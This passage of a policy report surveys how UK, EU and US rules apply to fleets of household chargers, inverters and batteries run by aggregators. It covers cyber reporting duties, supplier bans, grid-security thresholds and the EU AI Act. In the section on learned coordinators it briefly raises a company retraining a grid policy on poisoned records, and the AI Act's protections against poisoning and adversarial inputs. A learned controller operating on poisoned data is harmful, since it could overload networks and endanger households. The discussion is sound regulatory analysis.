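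The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of connected products, including chargers, inverters and heat pumps. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, describes this as more thorough reporting on a tighter timeline. Manufacturers must give the first warning within 24 hours, and Marrs (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*, questions whether businesses can manage that.

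The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and supply security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the products, normally at least five years. Products already on the market are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer changes them substantially. The Act would therefore not have required updates for the old controllers in the supermarket freezers, although manufacturers must now report attacks that exploit flaws in such products. The Act generally doesn't cover an independent aggregator's platform because the aggregator doesn't make the devices.

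### Restrictions on suppliers

Security checks on a product don't help if the manufacturer is hostile or if its government can give it orders. In October, European experts warned that hackers who controlled enough solar inverters could destabilise the grid (Boero, 2026, *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*). Even so, there appears to be no EU-wide ban on any supplier of household inverters.

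In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader power in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It would let the EU restrict suppliers in critical sectors, including energy, if they come from countries it considers a security risk. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree to it before it becomes law.

Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred manufacturers from countries it considers hostile, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The ban does not cover 10-kilowatt home systems, even if one manufacturer controls thousands of them through a single platform.

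Britain may follow with its own restrictions. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government was considering a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. A ban that covered large load controllers could affect what an aggregator buys for its platform, but it would be harder to apply to the devices, since households usually choose and buy those themselves.

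### The United States

The American grid's mandatory security standards, known as CIP, protect the bulk system of large power stations and high-voltage lines. NERC writes and enforces them under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. They apply to companies that NERC registers in particular roles, such as transmission operator or generator operator. Aggregator is not one of those roles, and federal law excludes local distribution equipment from the bulk system.

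A power plant must usually register with NERC if its combined capacity is above 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 megawatts) and it connects at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC has recently begun to register smaller solar, wind and battery plants, with capacities of at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connections at 60 kilovolts or more. Household devices don't meet either test, however many there are, because they connect to low-voltage local networks. A control centre for large generators faces stricter duties if it controls at least 1,500 megawatts, but only if the company running it is registered as a generator operator.

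EnergyHub's 3.4 gigawatts of household devices and Sunrun's Californian batteries therefore don't seem to bring either company under the CIP standards. A utility that uses such a fleet may be registered because of its other equipment, but its registration doesn't extend the standards to the aggregator's whole platform. The new standards that federal regulators ordered in July 2026 concern data centres.

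In 2020 the same federal regulator made it much easier for small fleets to enter the wholesale market. Its Order 2222 requires regional market operators to accept groups of small devices that total as little as 100 kilowatts. A fleet can sell to that market even if it is a tiny fraction of the size at which the security standards apply to a power plant. States can set their own conditions for devices and utility programmes. In 2024 the Department of Energy and the association of state utility regulators published basic security recommendations for local power networks and small energy devices, but these are voluntary unless a state adopts them.

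### Does any rule cover the learned component?

Most of these rules apply equally to a learned policy, an optimiser and a fixed timetable. The British licence requirement depends on who creates a command, regardless of how they choose it. The load control check would apply to false inputs, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does not explain whether the duty to use trusted data covers training data. If it doesn't, a company could check every price it receives and still retrain its policy on poisoned records.

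According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the October amendment to the British bill would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would follow in later legislation, after consultation with industry, so it is too early to say whether a misled or poisoned coordinator would count as such an incident.

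The EU's AI Act goes much further. It requires high-risk systems to be protected, where appropriate, against manipulated training data (poisoning attacks) and inputs designed to make a model fail (observation attacks). These requirements apply to a household coordinator only if it counts as high-risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A lawyer could argue that a coordinator meets the second part of this definition, because a faulty one might overload a transformer or contribute to a power cut.

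The Act's introductory text suggests otherwise. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A policy that picks the cheapest hours to charge cars probably doesn't qualify, because it has no protective purpose, but a learned system that monitors a line and disconnects load to stop it overheating probably does. A learned safety filter may or may not qualify, because the text also excludes components used solely for cyber security.

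Oddly, this could require a company to protect a learned safety filter against poisoning but not the learned coordinator that the filter checks. The introductory text guides courts but can't override the Act, so a coordinator for a fleet that the grid relies on to keep its frequency stable would be a difficult case.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Even then, companies will assess most such systems themselves, without an outside examiner. A company may also exempt its system by concluding that it poses no significant risk, as long as it records its reasons and registers the system.

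### Who checks, and what they can limit

| Rule | Who it covers | Size threshold | Position in December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British charger regulations | Sellers of private chargers | None | In force | Office for Product Safety and Standards |
| British licence | Load controllers and flexibility service providers | None decided; up to 35 MW under consideration | Required from March 2028 | Ofgem |
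| British cyber security bill | Large load controllers | 300 MW | Duties not yet in force | Energy department and Ofgem |
| NIS2 | Aggregators, among many others | 50 employees, or €10 million in turnover and assets | In force through national laws | National authorities |
| EU electricity code | Companies that could disturb cross-border flows | Score on an impact index | In force, with duties in stages | National authorities |
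| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | None | Reporting in force; the rest from December 2027 | Mostly the manufacturer, under national supervision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of high-risk AI | None | Apply from December 2027 | Mostly the provider, under national supervision |
| US CIP standards | Registered companies in the bulk system | Usually 75 MVA for a plant | In force | NERC and its regional bodies |

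The thresholds in the table determine which companies have duties, but they don't limit a fleet's size. Under the British bill, a company that grows from 200 to 3,000 megawatts would have to improve its security and report incidents, but it could still run all its devices from one platform, with one login system and one policy.

Britain's technical codes for the grid could still limit a fleet's total power, or how fast that power may change. The licence will require load controllers to join these codes and follow the relevant parts. Four of the 23 organisations that answered the question about this requirement disagreed with it, and several objected to joining before anyone had written the requirements. The government will let companies apply for a licence before they join, as long as they confirm that they intend to comply.

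The government plans to leave specific grid requirements to the bodies that manage the codes, which it thinks are better placed to choose them. It is working with the national system operator and local network companies on draft changes, which will go to public consultation. Respondents could then propose a rule that divides each fleet into segments of a fixed maximum size, like the simple method in the German charging study.
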